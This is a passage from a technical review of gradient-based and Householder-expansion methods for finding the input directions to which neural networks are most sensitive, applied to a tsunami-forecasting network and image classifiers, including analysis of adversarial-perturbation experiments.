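Later theory gives some support for this. *The Global Active Subspace Method* (2023) relies on an inequality due to Tropp that bounds the probability of a large error in a sum of random matrices. For an average over M independent samples, the bound is the matrix dimension D multiplied by a term that shrinks exponentially with M, so the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of D. Keeping the probability of failure below 1% takes about 1.4 times as many samples when each input has 92,160 numbers as when it has 784, provided the gradients are equally variable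 in both cases.

That proviso may fail, and *A Probabilistic Subspace Bound with Application to Active Subspaces* (2018) warns that sampled gradients need not give matrices that cluster tightly around their mean. The cut-off also matters because, according to *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014), the error in the estimated subspace is inversely proportional to the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. A two-dimensional subspace can therefore be easier to estimate than a one-dimensional one. A simple check is to split the 613 events into halves and measure the largest angle between the subspaces computed from each half. If the angle is large, the subspace depends mostly on which earthquakes were in the sample.

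### The error from discarding the other directions

Suppose we keep the coordinates along n leading eigenvectors and discard the rest. The best prediction from the kept coordinates alone is the average output over all inputs that share them. Constantine and colleagues show that its mean squared error is at most

K · (λₙ₊₁ + … + λ_D)

where K is a constant that depends on the distribution of the inputs. The proof is short. Hold the kept coordinates fixed, so that only the discarded ones vary. A Poincaré inequality then applies, which limits the variance of a function to a constant times its mean squared gradient. Averaging over the kept coordinates gives the mean squared gradient along all discarded directions, and that is exactly the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

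The theorem assumes that the inputs have a bounded probability density that is positive throughout their domain, and that the function is absolutely continuous and square-integrable. K is often unknown, but Zahm and colleagues remove it by assuming Gaussian inputs with a non-singular covariance matrix Σ, meaning that the data vary in every direction. They also change the eigenvalue problem to Cv = λΣ⁻¹v. This ranks directions by how much the output varies across the data, rather than by how much it changes per unit of input length, as C alone does.

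The theorem of Zahm and colleagues requires a continuously differentiable function. A ReLU network has kinks, so it does not meet this requirement, but Cui and colleagues prove a version of the bound for networks built from convolutions, ReLUs, max-pooling and other common layers, as long as the inputs are bounded. The assumption that the inputs have a density is harder to meet. The tsunami records lie on a surface with far fewer than 92,160 dimensions, so they have no density in the full input space, and their covariance matrix is singular. An analyst could apply the bound only within the data subspace, but data on a curved surface would have no density there either, because the surface does not fill the subspace.

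Errors in the estimated eigenvectors make the bound looser. If they are off by at most ε (in the matrix 2-norm), it becomes

K · (ε√(sum of kept eigenvalues) + √(sum of discarded eigenvalues))²

If the kept eigenvalues add up to 100 and the discarded ones to 0.01, the bound is 0.01K with the exact eigenvectors and 1.21K with ε = 0.1. A small tilt raises the bound this much because the discarded directions then include some of the strong response.

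The version of the bound in Zahm and colleagues' paper is exact for linear functions and Gaussian data, but it does badly on functions that oscillate quickly. One example is sin(x₁) + 0.5 sin(4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. The first term has variance 0.43 and the second 0.125, so a one-variable approximation should keep x₁. But the gradient method keeps x₂, because the mean squared gradient is 2.0 for x₂ and only 0.57 for x₁. Zahm and colleagues construct a family of such functions for which minimising the bound selects the worst possible directions.

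This is a much smaller problem for robustness than for approximation. Near the origin, a step of 0.01 along x₂ moves the output twice as far as the same step along x₁. The ranking reverses only for larger steps, because the second term can change by at most 1 while the first can change by 2.

### PCA and the gradient matrix on three inputs

Suppose that a network has learned the function x₁ + 50x₂ + 20x₃, and that the three inputs are independent in the training data, with standard deviations of 1, 0.01 and 0.

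The variances are 1, 0.0001 and 0. PCA keeps the first axis, which explains 99.99% of the input variance. The Jacobian is the row (1, 50, 20) at every input, so C has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 1 + 2,500 + 400 = 2,901. Its eigenvector is about (0.02, 0.93, 0.37), which is nearly perpendicular to the axis that PCA keeps.

The data-weighted method of Zahm and colleagues gives a third answer. Their theorem requires nonzero variance, so x₃, which has none, must be removed before the calculation. The method then keeps the combination x₁ + 50x₂ of the other two inputs.

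We can compare the methods by taking a perturbation of size 0.01 along each axis, removing the part each method discards, and computing how much the remainder changes the output.

| Perturbed input | True output change | PCA direction | Leading eigenvector of C | Data-weighted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₃ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

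PCA misses the two perturbations that matter, those along x₂ and x₃. The error along x₂ is serious even on ordinary data, because 0.01 is one standard deviation of that input. Across the training set, x₂ accounts for 20% of the output variance but only 0.01% of the input variance. The data-weighted method predicts the effect of x₂ correctly. It predicts zero effect for x₃, which is harmless for inputs that resemble the training data, where x₃ never changes, but a faulty sensor could change x₃. Only plain C predicts all three effects correctly, because derivatives exist in every direction, including those in which the training data doesn't vary.

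Cui and colleagues make a similar comparison using the function x₁ − x₂ − 1, with its two inputs spread evenly over a square. The leading eigenvector of C is the direction (1, −1), and a step of 0.3 along it changes the output by 0.42. They take the principal direction to be (1, 1), and moving along it doesn't change the output. The contrast is partly an artefact, because they didn't subtract the mean from the data. After centring, the inputs vary equally in all directions, so PCA has no unique principal direction to find. The example with unequal standard deviations doesn't have this problem.

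### Where the average misleads

Averaging over inputs can hide a direction that matters at only a few of them. Suppose the forecast moves ten units per unit of perturbation along some direction at one of the 613 training events, and doesn't move at all at the other 612. The eigenvalue for that direction is 100/613, or about 0.16. A direction with a rate of one at every event has an eigenvalue of 1 and ranks higher, although an attacker who could choose the event could move the forecast ten times as far with a small perturbation of the same size along the first direction. Recording the largest value of |Jv| for each direction, as well as the mean, helps only with directions the analyst has already identified. Finding the rest takes a separate calculation at each input.

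The sample may also contain no inputs where the network is sensitive. Constantine and colleagues note that if a function varies only in a small part of its domain, sampled gradients may not reveal the directions along which it varies. If the network is sensitive to a certain fault only during a type of earthquake that makes up 0.1% of events, a random sample of 613 events has a 54% chance of containing none of that type.

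The error bound is also limited because it averages only over inputs drawn from the data distribution, and a perturbed input usually doesn't come from that distribution. In the three-input example, discarding x₃ causes zero error on the data, yet a perturbation of 0.01 along x₃ changes the output by 0.2. Plain C avoids this mistake, but only for perturbations small enough that the Jacobian stays roughly constant.

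A partial remedy is to replace the covariance of the data with the covariance of the expected perturbations. Where the response is close to linear, the eigenvalues then add up to the mean squared output change that those perturbations cause. In the three-input example, independent noise with standard deviation 0.01 on each input gives an output standard deviation of 0.54, nearly all of it from x₂ and x₃. Applying this to the tsunami network would require a model of GNSS noise and sensor faults, but the result would be more relevant than one based on the covariance of simulated earthquakes.

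### Dominant directions in image classifiers

Cui and colleagues applied the method to classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs. They used gradients of the loss, the error that training minimises, whereas the definition above uses gradients of the full output. This takes less computation, because each image needs one gradient instead of one per class, but it changes what the matrix measures. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀ times the error in the predicted probabilities, so an image that the network classifies correctly and with near certainty contributes almost nothing, even if the output is very sensitive to changes in that image. For a forecasting network trained on squared error, a perfectly fitted event would contribute zero. The Jacobian of the forecast is therefore the better choice for studying the tsunami network.

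Their first experiment used VGG-19, a standard convolutional network. They treated the values at an intermediate layer as the input to the rest of the network and counted the important directions there. In layers 4 to 7, which have between 8,192 and 16,384 values each, they found 105, 84, 54 and 36 important directions, respectively.

Cui and colleagues define the count as the number of directions needed to reach 95% of the eigenvalue sum, but these figures seem to correspond to about 90%. Their working formula compares the square roots of the sums, and 0.95 squared is about 0.90. The paper's results are consistent with this, since 50 directions at layer 7 still left out 6% of the sum. A correct 95% count there would be above 50 but still tiny compared with 16,384.

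They also tested whether the discarded directions were needed by replacing everything after layer 7 with a projection onto 50 directions, followed by a quadratic polynomial, and retraining the result. The new network reached 93.38% accuracy, compared with 93.28% for the original, and used about an eighth of the storage.

The same treatment worked less well on ResNet-110, a network in which each block adds its result to its own input. Accuracy fell from 93.78% to 90.48% at best, because the eigenvalues decreased more slowly. Cui and colleagues suggest that this happens because the addition puts an identity matrix into each block's Jacobian, which makes a low rank less likely. So we can't assume that every architecture has a small number of dominant directions. The tsunami network is a plain chain of layers, so its structure is closer to VGG-19's.

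### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that changes a classifier's answer on most images when added to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-workers, who introduced the idea, linked these perturbations to a subspace shared across images. For each of many images, they found the shortest step across the classifier's decision boundary, which is perpendicular to the boundary there, and they applied an SVD to the directions of these steps. The singular values fell off much faster than those of random vectors, which are nearly equal. They would also have been nearly equal if the boundaries near different images were unrelated. The fast decay means that steps in a few directions cross the boundary near many images.

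The leading eigenvector of C is a natural candidate for such a pattern, since no perturbation of the same length has a larger mean squared effect, to first order. The attack by Cui and colleagues computes this eigenvector, tries steps of several sizes along it in both directions, and keeps one that changes more answers. It then recomputes C at the shifted images and repeats, shrinking the pattern whenever its norm exceeds a limit. Recomputing C accounts for changes in the Jacobian as the inputs move away from the data.

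With a norm of 10, the attack changed the following shares of answers on test images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-workers published the comparison method.

| Images | Gradient-matrix attack | Earlier universal attack | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, ten classes) | 73.3% | 49.1% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 59.9% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 83.5% | 77.4% | 52.0% |

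The gap between the first and last columns is good evidence that position matters far more than size. The gap between the two attacks is weaker evidence because Cui and colleagues stopped the earlier method after ten iterations to save time, whereas its standard version has no iteration limit.

These perturbations were also large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a Fashion-MNIST image of 784 pixels has a norm of at most 28, so a perturbation of norm 10 has a relative size of at least 36%. Rim and colleagues' instability test for the tsunami network uses perturbations with a relative size of 0.5%.

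Networks trained on the same images seem to be sensitive to some of the same directions. On CIFAR-10, a pattern computed for one of five networks (four ResNets and VGG-19) changed between 54% and 88% of the other networks' answers. The lowest rate, from applying the small ResNet-20's pattern to VGG-19, was still three times the rate for a random pattern. An attacker therefore may not need access to the network being attacked.

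### The gradient matrix and the first layer's weights

In work on how networks learn features, C has another name, the average gradient outer product. Radhakrishnan and co-workers use it to explain which features a network picks up in training. Part of the connection is simple algebra. If the first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix W, the chain rule gives J = BW, where B is the Jacobian of everything after that multiplication. Then

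C = Wᵀ · (average of BᵀB) · W

so every direction with a nonzero eigenvalue lies in the span of the rows of W. The tsunami network's first convolution limits its sensitive directions in this way.

Radhakrishnan and co-workers make the much stronger claim that training makes WᵀW approximately proportional to a power of C. The weights would then give the relative strength of the directions as well as their span. They support this with measurements on trained networks. They also built a method that, without backpropagation, alternates between fitting a predictor and reweighting the inputs by its gradient matrix. The algebra holds for any network, but the proportionality is an empirical regularity, so an analyst should check it on the network in question before using weights in place of gradients.

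### The dimension of high-confidence regions

All these methods start from derivatives at particular inputs. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) takes a more global approach. For each class, it studies the dimension of the region of input space where the classifier gives that class a probability above 50%.

Their method relies on how flat subspaces intersect. In three dimensions, a random line almost always meets a given plane but almost always misses another line. In general, two random flat subspaces meet when their dimensions add up to at least D, the dimension of the whole space. Fort and colleagues picked a training image from outside the target class, drew a random subspace of dimension k through it, and searched that subspace for a point that the network assigned to the target class. They repeated this for many values of k and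 found the value k* at which the probability of finding such a point reached 50%. The estimated dimension of the target class's region is D − k*.

The regions are not flat, and they all have the full D dimensions in the ordinary sense, because the output is continuous and each region therefore contains a small ball around every point in it. Fort and colleagues instead define an effective dimension using the Gaussian width. They project the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting image and average how far the projection extends along random Gaussian vectors. The effective dimension is the square of this average. It is about n for a flat n-dimensional subspace through the starting image, and a theorem by Gordon relates it to the chance that a random subspace misses the region.

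CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values. For a well-trained ResNet, the region of inputs confidently assigned to each class had more than 3,000 dimensions, so a random subspace of fewer than 72 dimensions was enough to reach any class. The images themselves vary in far fewer directions, with about 98 principal components explaining 90% of the variance in a single class. The network therefore confidently classifies a very wide range of inputs that look nothing like the training data.

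The number k* also gives a rough lower bound on the dimension of the sensitivity subspace. If a network responds to only m directions, a random m-dimensional subspace almost always covers all of them, so a search within it can reach any output the network can produce. Therefore k* cannot be much larger than m, but it can be much smaller. For example, a network that computes the sum of the squares of its inputs responds to all D directions, but a search along a single random line can make its output arbitrarily large.

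Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust. They trained WideResNets of 11 widths from 15 random starting points each. Networks with a smaller k*, which indicates a higher-dimensional region, lost less accuracy under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel and under the 15 types of corruption in a standard test collection. Because the search takes a lot of computation, they measured k* for only two of the ten classes in this comparison. The regions' dimension rose with the width of the network and the number of training images, and it fell when they trained on random labels.

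This is a correlation across networks that also differ in accuracy, so it doesn't show that a higher dimension causes robustness. Ensembles are a clear exception to the pattern, since averaging the predictions of several networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. For small ensembles, k* grew roughly in proportion to the number of members. An ensemble is confident only where most of its members are, so its high-confidence regions are roughly the intersections of theirs.

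The search can also move any distance from the starting image. A k* of 50 means that 50 random directions are enough to reach a class at some distance, and that distance could be many times larger than any plausible noise. The singular values of the Jacobian are much more informative for a perturbation of 0.5%.

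## Computing a low-dimensional input subspace from the weights at a single input

Computing the full Jacobian of the tsunami network at one input takes 768 backward passes. The low-rank Householder expansion (LRHE) of Rim and colleagues finds a small set of candidate directions with far less computation, using only the trained weights and one input, such as the record of a single earthquake. Because LRHE uses a single input, the subspace these directions span generally changes from one earthquake to the next. The training data affect it only through the weights, so it contains no direct information about how the data vary. Johnson and Rim point out that it doesn't depend on the correct answer either, so a warning centre could compute it before anyone knows how high the wave will be.

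The expansion improves on an older bound, the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. A matrix's norm is its largest singular value, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so a network can stretch a small input change by at most this product. If all 17 layers of the tsunami network had norm 2, the product would be 131,072. The true factor is usually far lower, because the direction in which one layer stretches its input the most rarely lines up with that of the next layer. The bound is also the same for a network with its ReLUs removed, so it can't separate the effect of the activations from that of the weights, as Rim and colleagues wanted to do.

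### Writing ReLU as a reflection

Let z be the list of values that enter an activation layer, and let |z| be the same list with every minus sign removed. Then

ReLU(z) = ½(z + |z|)

because a positive entry is averaged with itself and a negative entry with its opposite.

The lists z and |z| have the same length as vectors, so a single mirror reflection turns one into the other. A Householder reflection, I − 2vvᵀ, reverses the component of a vector along a unit vector v and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone. To take z to |z|, v must point along the difference between them:

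v = (|z| − z) / ‖|z| − z‖

Substituting |z| = (I − 2vvᵀ)z into the first equation gives

ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z

The entries of |z| − z are zero where z is positive and twice the magnitude of z where it is negative. So v is the negative part of z with its sign reversed and its length scaled to 1. Subtracting the component of z along v sets the negative entries of z to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If z has no negative entries, v is zero and the layer leaves z unchanged.

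For example, take z = (3, −4, −1). The difference |z| − z is (0, 8, 2), so v = (0, 4, 1)/√17. The component of z along v is −√17, and subtracting it leaves (3, 0, 0), which is ReLU(z).

The tsunami network uses leaky units that halve negative values, so only half of that component is removed, and the matrix becomes I − ½vvᵀ. The appendix of the 2024 paper drops a factor of two in this step, which would give I − ¼vvᵀ and multiply negative values by three quarters. A poster by Rim and colleagues incorrectly gives the matrix for an ordinary ReLU as I − 2vvᵀ, which returns |z|. Neither error changes v, so the directions below are unaffected, but computing their strengths requires the right factor.

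### Multiplying through the layers

A network with L weight matrices has an activation after each one except the last. If we leave out the constant terms, a three-layer network is

f(x) = W₃(I − v₂v₂ᵀ)W₂(I − v₁v₁ᵀ)W₁x

where v₁ and v₂ come from the values at the two activation layers when the input is x. Multiplying out the brackets gives four matrices:

- W₃W₂W₁
- −(W₃W₂v₁)(v₁ᵀW₁)
- −(W₃v₂)(v₂ᵀW₂W₁)
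- (W₃v₂)(v₂ᵀW₂v₁)(v₁ᵀW₁)

The first matrix is the network with its activations removed. Rim and colleagues call it F₀, and it is the same for every input. Each of the other matrices is a column times a row, so it has rank one. In the last matrix, the middle bracket is a single number, which scales the matrix without changing its directions.

With L layers, there are 2^(L − 1) terms, because each activation contributes either I or −vvᵀ. F_σ is the sum of all the terms except F₀, which is the only one that does not depend on the input. The terms in F_σ are rank-one matrices that share a small number of rows and columns, which limits the rank of F_σ despite the number of terms. Suppose that a term takes −vvᵀ at several layers, of which k is the lowest and m the highest. Only weight matrices appear below layer k and above layer m, and the factors in between multiply to a number, so the term is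 a multiple of the column W_L…Wₘ₊₁vₘ times the row vₖᵀWₖ…W₁.

The term therefore responds to only one input direction,

ψₖ = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ…Wₖᵀvₖ

which depends on the lowest layer and not on which higher layers were chosen. There are L − 1 possible values of k, so all the terms together respond to at most L − 1 input directions. The same argument for m limits the output directions to L − 1. The rank of F_σ is therefore at most L − 1. (One line of the 2024 appendix swaps the two indices and pairs the column of the lowest layer with the row of the highest, but the line before it has them the right way round.)

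The tsunami network has nine convolutions and eight transpose convolutions, so L = 17 and F_σ has rank at most 16, while the input has 92,160 dimensions. Rim and colleagues assign one binary digit to each layer, which gives 2¹⁷ − 1 = 131,071 input-dependent terms. No activation follows the last layer, so only 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 of these are nonzero. Johnson and Rim count only the nonzero terms.

Rim and colleagues found the shared directions by computing 3L terms, which is 51 here, and applying an SVD to the results. If the 51 terms were drawn at random, they would reveal only about six of the 16 input directions on average, because half of all the nonzero terms first take −vvᵀ at layer 1, a quarter at layer 2, and so on. The 16 terms that take −vvᵀ at exactly one layer are enough to reveal all 16 directions, because each takes it at a different layer.

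### Computing the directions

Johnson and Rim give a simpler recipe, which computes the input directions without sampling any terms.

1. Run the network on the input and record the values before and after each activation.
2. At layer k, subtract the values before the activation from the values after it. The result is zero for active units and positive for inactive ones, and it is proportional to vₖ.
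3. Multiply the result by Wₖᵀ, then by the transposed weights of each earlier layer down to W₁ᵀ, skipping the activations. This gives ψₖ up to its length.
4. Repeat for every activation layer, and convert the directions into an orthonormal set with a QR factorisation.

Each ψₖ is a list of 92,160 numbers, so an analyst can plot it as a pattern of ground motion at the 60 stations. Constant terms in the layers affect ψₖ only by changing which units are negative and by how much. The same method works for leaky units, because halving the difference doesn't change its direction.

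An ordinary backward pass multiplies by the same transposed weights, but at each activation it also sets the signal to zero at inactive units (or halves it, in the tsunami network). The recipe omits this step, so ψₖ isn't a gradient of the forecast.

ψ₁ is the direction in which a small input step most quickly reduces the Euclidean norm of the negative part of the first activation layer. Since vₖ weights each inactive unit in proportion to how negative it is, a unit at −4 counts four times as much as a unit at −1. This weighting is strange for studying small perturbations, which are more likely to switch on units just below zero.

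Computing each ψₖ takes at most one pass back through the layers, so computing all 16 takes less than 16 passes, compared with 768 for the full Jacobian. Rim and colleagues estimate that the whole basis takes about as much computation as one evaluation of the network, which is a fair estimate for one direction.

The directions ψ₁ to ψ₁₆ show where F_σ can respond but not how strongly. Finding the strength requires the SVD of F_σ, with singular values d₁, d₂ and so on. Rim and colleagues estimated the SVD by computing every term, which they described as computationally intensive. Johnson and Rim call the sum over all the terms prohibitive and use the unranked directions instead.

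The exponential sum is avoidable, however. If we add up all the terms that have the same lowest layer, the choices at the higher layers combine into the original brackets again:

F_σ = −(g₁ψ₁ᵀ + g₂ψ₂ᵀ + … + g₁₆ψ₁₆ᵀ)

Here gₖ is the output of applying the remaining layers to vₖ, starting just after activation k, with each activation replaced by its own I − vvᵀ. For leaky units, every vvᵀ has a factor of ½. Grouping the terms this way leaves 16 instead of 65,535. QR factorisations of the two sets of vectors then reduce the problem to the SVD of a 16 × 16 matrix, which takes almost no time. The grouping also gives a shorter proof of the rank bound.

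The singular values matter because F_σ is only part of the map. F₀ can respond to hundreds of other directions, and it can partly or completely cancel F_σ. By the triangle inequality, a unit step along the first singular direction moves the output of the combined map by at least d₁ minus the norm of F₀. This lower bound is 45 if d₁ is 50 and the norm of F₀ is 5, but zero if both are 50. Rim and colleagues assume a case like the first, where F₀ is well behaved and F_σ is not, when they argue for a link with adversarial examples.

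### Max-pooling

The derivation requires every layer to be either an activation or a linear map plus a constant. Convolutions with any stride or padding are linear, and so is average pooling. Max-pooling is not linear, and the tsunami network has nine max-pooling layers.

Rim and colleagues freeze the pooling layers at the chosen input. They record the position of the larger value in each pair and replace the layer with a fixed matrix that selects those positions. In their example, the layer reduces (−0.0803, −0.3806, −0.2336, 0.0252) to (−0.0803, 0.0252), so the frozen layer always selects the first and fourth entries. This matrix can be merged with the neighbouring convolution and adds no directions to the subspace. But the selection differs between earthquakes, so F₀ is no longer the same for every input.

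A frozen pooling layer matches the real one exactly until a perturbation changes which value is larger. That can happen easily in a slowly varying record, where neighbouring values are close. The frozen layer then selects the smaller value, but its error is at most the amount the perturbation changed the difference between the two values.

Johnson and Rim avoid freezing by writing the maximum in terms of ReLUs:

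max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

Max pooling over two values can be written as max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). The first a must pass through the activation layer unchanged, so it is written as ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a). The pooling layer then becomes a linear map that computes a, −a and b − a, followed by a ReLU and a second linear map that adds the results with weights 1, −1 and 1. With a = 2 and b = 5, the values after the ReLU are 2, 0 and 3, and the result is 5. The rewritten network computes the same function as the original and needs no retraining.

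If a and b can't be negative, ReLU(a) equals a, so the two values a and b − a are enough. Leaky units let negative values through, so the tsunami network would need all three values, a, −a and b − a. Its first pooling layer would take 32,768 values in 16,384 pairs and compute 49,152 values before the ReLU, three per pair.

Taking the maximum of more than two values requires several rounds of pairwise comparisons. The usual 2 × 2 pooling of images takes two rounds, so it adds two ReLU layers. Johnson and Rim's network for handwritten digits has two such pooling layers, which add four directions to the three from its ordinary activations, for a total of seven. The tsunami network pools only along time, so each of its nine pooling layers would add one direction, raising the limit from 16 to 25.

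### Does the frozen map match the network near the input?

The expansion reproduces the network's output exactly at the input used to compute it. To study perturbations, Rim and colleagues keep the vectors v₁, v₂ and so on fixed at their values for that input and apply the same matrices to nearby inputs. They state that the result agrees with the network to first order, meaning that the error shrinks faster than the perturbation.

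This is not true in general. The following counterexample comes from neither paper and uses the earlier z = (3, −4, −1), with v = (0, 4, 1)/√17. Adding the small change (0, 0.01, −0.04) to z gives (3, −3.99, −1.04). The last two entries remain negative, so ReLU still returns (3, 0, 0), and the true response to the change is zero.

The change is perpendicular to v, since 4 × 0.01 − 1 × 0.04 = 0. The frozen matrix I − vvᵀ removes only the component along v, so the whole change passes through and the frozen output is (3, 0.01, −0.04). The last entry is negative, which no ReLU can produce. The error is as large as the change and shrinks in proportion to it, so it is of first order.

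The next table shows how much of a small change each version passes on, for three perpendicular directions.

| Direction of the change | ReLU | Frozen ReLU | Leaky ReLU, slope ½ | Frozen leaky ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | all | all | all | all |
| (0, 4, 1) | none | none | half | half |
| (0, 1, −4) | none | all | half | all |

The frozen map is wrong only in the last row, where the negative entries change in different proportions. This changes the direction of v, which the frozen map keeps fixed. A matrix of ones and zeros that records which units are active avoids this error because it stays constant until a unit switches. Both matrices take (3, −4, −1) to (3, 0, 0), but they can map nearby vectors differently.

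Standard results about gradients and reflections confirm this. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers* (2023) gives the gradient of a single ReLU unit as its weights multiplied by a step function, which is zero when the unit is inactive, so an inactive unit doesn't pass on small changes. *Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal plus Low-Rank Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a product of k Householder reflections differs from the identity by a matrix of rank at most k. One reflection therefore can't reverse the signs of the second and third entries of every list near z, not just z itself, because that transformation differs from the identity by a matrix of rank two.

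If m entries are negative, ReLU blocks m independent directions and the frozen map blocks one. The two agree to first order only when m is zero or one. If its convolutions preserve length, the tsunami network's first activation layer acts on 16,384 values (64 channels of 256 samples). If half of them are negative, the frozen layer should halve 8,192 independent directions, but it halves only one and passes the other 8,191 in full. The error is smaller with leaky units than with ordinary ReLUs, but it can recur at each of the 16 activations.

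Rim and colleagues note that their linearisation, unlike some others, doesn't preserve the zeros that ReLU produces. They also mention extensions of higher rank. Using a separate reflection for every negative entry would make the frozen map exact near the input, but the rank bound would then grow with the number of inactive units, so the low rank would be lost.

Johnson and Rim make the narrower claim that the approximation is accurate to first order within a cone about the input. A change that only rescales z does not change v, so the frozen layer handles it exactly. For changes close to that direction, the error is a small fraction of the change, but it still shrinks only in proportion to the size of the change. An adversarial search is not restricted to changes near that direction.

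### The subspace depends on how the network is written

The rank bound fails to describe the Jacobian of a complete network whose input is the same three numbers, (3, −4, −1), and whose two weight matrices are both the identity. This network just applies a ReLU to its input. L is 2 and F_σ has rank one. The Jacobian has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so it differs from F₀, the identity, by a matrix of rank two.

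The LRHE subspace has one direction, v = (0, 4, 1)/√17. A small step along v changes only inactive units, so the output doesn't change. The network does respond to its first input, but that direction is perpendicular to the subspace. Here F₀ passes a step along v in full and F_σ subtracts all of it, so the subspace contains only what the activation removed.

Johnson and Rim write that the singular directions of F_σ are by construction those that the composed network amplifies most strongly. In this example, the only singular direction has no effect on the network's output. In real networks, the rows of the weight matrices overlap, so a step along ψ₁ also changes active units and can change the output a great deal, depending on the trained weights.

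Rewriting a max-pooling layer can change the subspace even when the function stays the same. At a = 2 and b = 5, max(a, b) outputs b, so the true sensitive direction is b alone.

- Johnson and Rim's general form computes a, −a and b − a, which are 2, −2 and 3. Only −a is negative, and the recipe returns the direction of a, to which the maximum doesn't respond.
- Swapping the roles of a and b gives 5, −5 and −3. The recipe now returns the direction (3, −8), with a first and b second.
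- The shorter form for nonnegative values computes a and b − a, which are 2 and 3. Nothing is negative, so there is no direction at all.

All three forms represent the same function exactly, so their Jacobians are identical. The LRHE subspace, however, also depends on the sequence of linear maps and activations used to write the function. The limit of 16 directions for the tsunami network therefore comes from the expansion with frozen pooling. The true Jacobian can have a much higher rank, up to the 512 allowed by the network's narrowest layer if the convolutions preserve length.

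The algebra does not establish whether the tsunami network is especially sensitive along its 16 directions. Rim and colleagues conjecture a link between F_σ and adversarial examples. Testing it requires perturbing real inputs inside and outside the subspace, then running the original network, with nothing frozen, on the perturbed inputs.

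## Tests of the computed subspace on tsunami forecasts and handwritten digits

Rim and colleagues ran such a test on the tsunami network in 2024. They searched for a damaging perturbation of an earthquake record, split it into parts inside and outside the LRHE subspace, and fed each part to the original network. Johnson and Rim ran a related test on handwritten digits in August 2026 and added a control with random directions.

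The 2024 study first checked the algebra on an untrained network with seven layers of 30 units. The expansion allows at most six input directions for this network, and the singular values of the sampled directions did fall to rounding error after the sixth. When the random weights had a negative bias, the norm of F_σ could reach 200 times that of F₀. But these norms describe the frozen map, so they don't show that the network itself is unstable.

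### Splitting a worst-case perturbation of a tsunami record

Rim and colleagues started from the PGD perturbation mentioned earlier, which has a relative size of 0.5% and changed the forecast by 36%. Another perturbation of the same size might change the forecast more, because PGD can miss the worst case. On Johnson and Rim's digit network, 20 runs of 1,000 PGD steps changed the answer on 9.79% of test images, while AutoAttack, a standard package of several attacks, changed it on 28.01% with perturbations of the same size.

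Rim and colleagues then projected the tsunami perturbation onto the 16 LRHE directions to get the part inside the subspace, and subtracted that from the whole to get the part outside. They rescaled both parts to a relative size of 0.5%, so that a part would not seem harmless just because it was small. They also tried steps of the same size along individual singular directions of F_σ.

| Perturbation of relative size 0.5% | Change in forecast | Amplification |
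|---|---|---|
| Complete PGD perturbation | 36% | 72 |
| Part inside the subspace, rescaled | 34% | 68 |
| Part outside the subspace, rescaled | 8% | 16 |
| Third singular direction of F_σ | 29% | 58 |

The 8% output change comes from a figure caption in the paper, and a poster by Rim and colleagues gives the same number. The paper's running text gives an output change of 3% for an input change of 2%, but that input change doesn't fit a perturbation already rescaled to 0.5%, so 8% is the more credible figure. It is below the paper's 10% threshold for an instability. The caption describes the output change as close to the size of the input perturbation, but it is 16 times as large.

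The paper doesn't report how much of the PGD perturbation lay inside the subspace, and the rescaled results don't show it directly. We can estimate the share from the other results if we assume that the forecast responds in proportion to the perturbation. Let a and b be the lengths of the inside and outside parts, as fractions of the whole, so that a² + b² = 1. The complete perturbation can then change the forecast by at most 34a + 8b percent. This bound peaks at √(34² + 8²), or 34.9%, when a is 0.97. The measured 36% is slightly higher, either because the response isn't quite proportional or because of rounding. A perturbation with equal parts inside and outside could reach only about 30%, so most of the PGD perturbation probably lay inside the subspace. A random perturbation would typically have only about 1.3% of its length there (√(16/92,160)).

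The single-direction result is harder to interpret. If F_σ alone drove the forecast, its first singular direction should do the most damage, but Rim and colleagues show the first six and single out the third. If the third was the worst, the order of the singular values does not reliably indicate which direction does the most damage, perhaps because F₀ cancels part of the response or because the frozen map differs from the real network.

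### What a random subspace would have done

The tsunami study has no control with a random subspace, but earlier work suggests what one would have shown. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues confined PGD to random subspaces of the input space, drawing a new subspace for each image and varying its dimension and the permitted perturbation size. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST and larger networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

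When they limited the Euclidean norm, the success rate depended on the perturbation size ε and the subspace dimension k almost entirely through the product ε√(k/D). A linear function behaves the same way because its best perturbation within a subspace points along the gradient's projection onto that subspace. For a random subspace, that projection has about √(k/D) of the gradient's length.

The square root of 16/92,160 is 0.013, so a search in a random 16-dimensional subspace would need perturbations about 76 times as large to do the same damage as a search in the full input space. If this rule carries over from classifiers to forecasts, the best perturbation of size 0.5% in such a subspace would change the forecast by about 0.5%. The part of the PGD perturbation inside the LRHE subspace changed it by 34%. The missing comparison with a random subspace would therefore probably have shown that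 the LRHE directions affect the forecast much more.

A search outside the LRHE subspace would be more informative. The part that changed the forecast by 8% was the remainder of a perturbation found by searching all 92,160 dimensions, and that search didn't optimise the remainder to do damage by itself. PGD confined to the other 92,144 dimensions could find a perturbation that changes the forecast considerably more.

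The results also cover only one of the 25 networks in the ensemble, and the paper shows them for individual records instead of giving statistics over the test set. A perturbation designed for one network may have less effect on the average of the 25 forecasts.

### Noise in the station data

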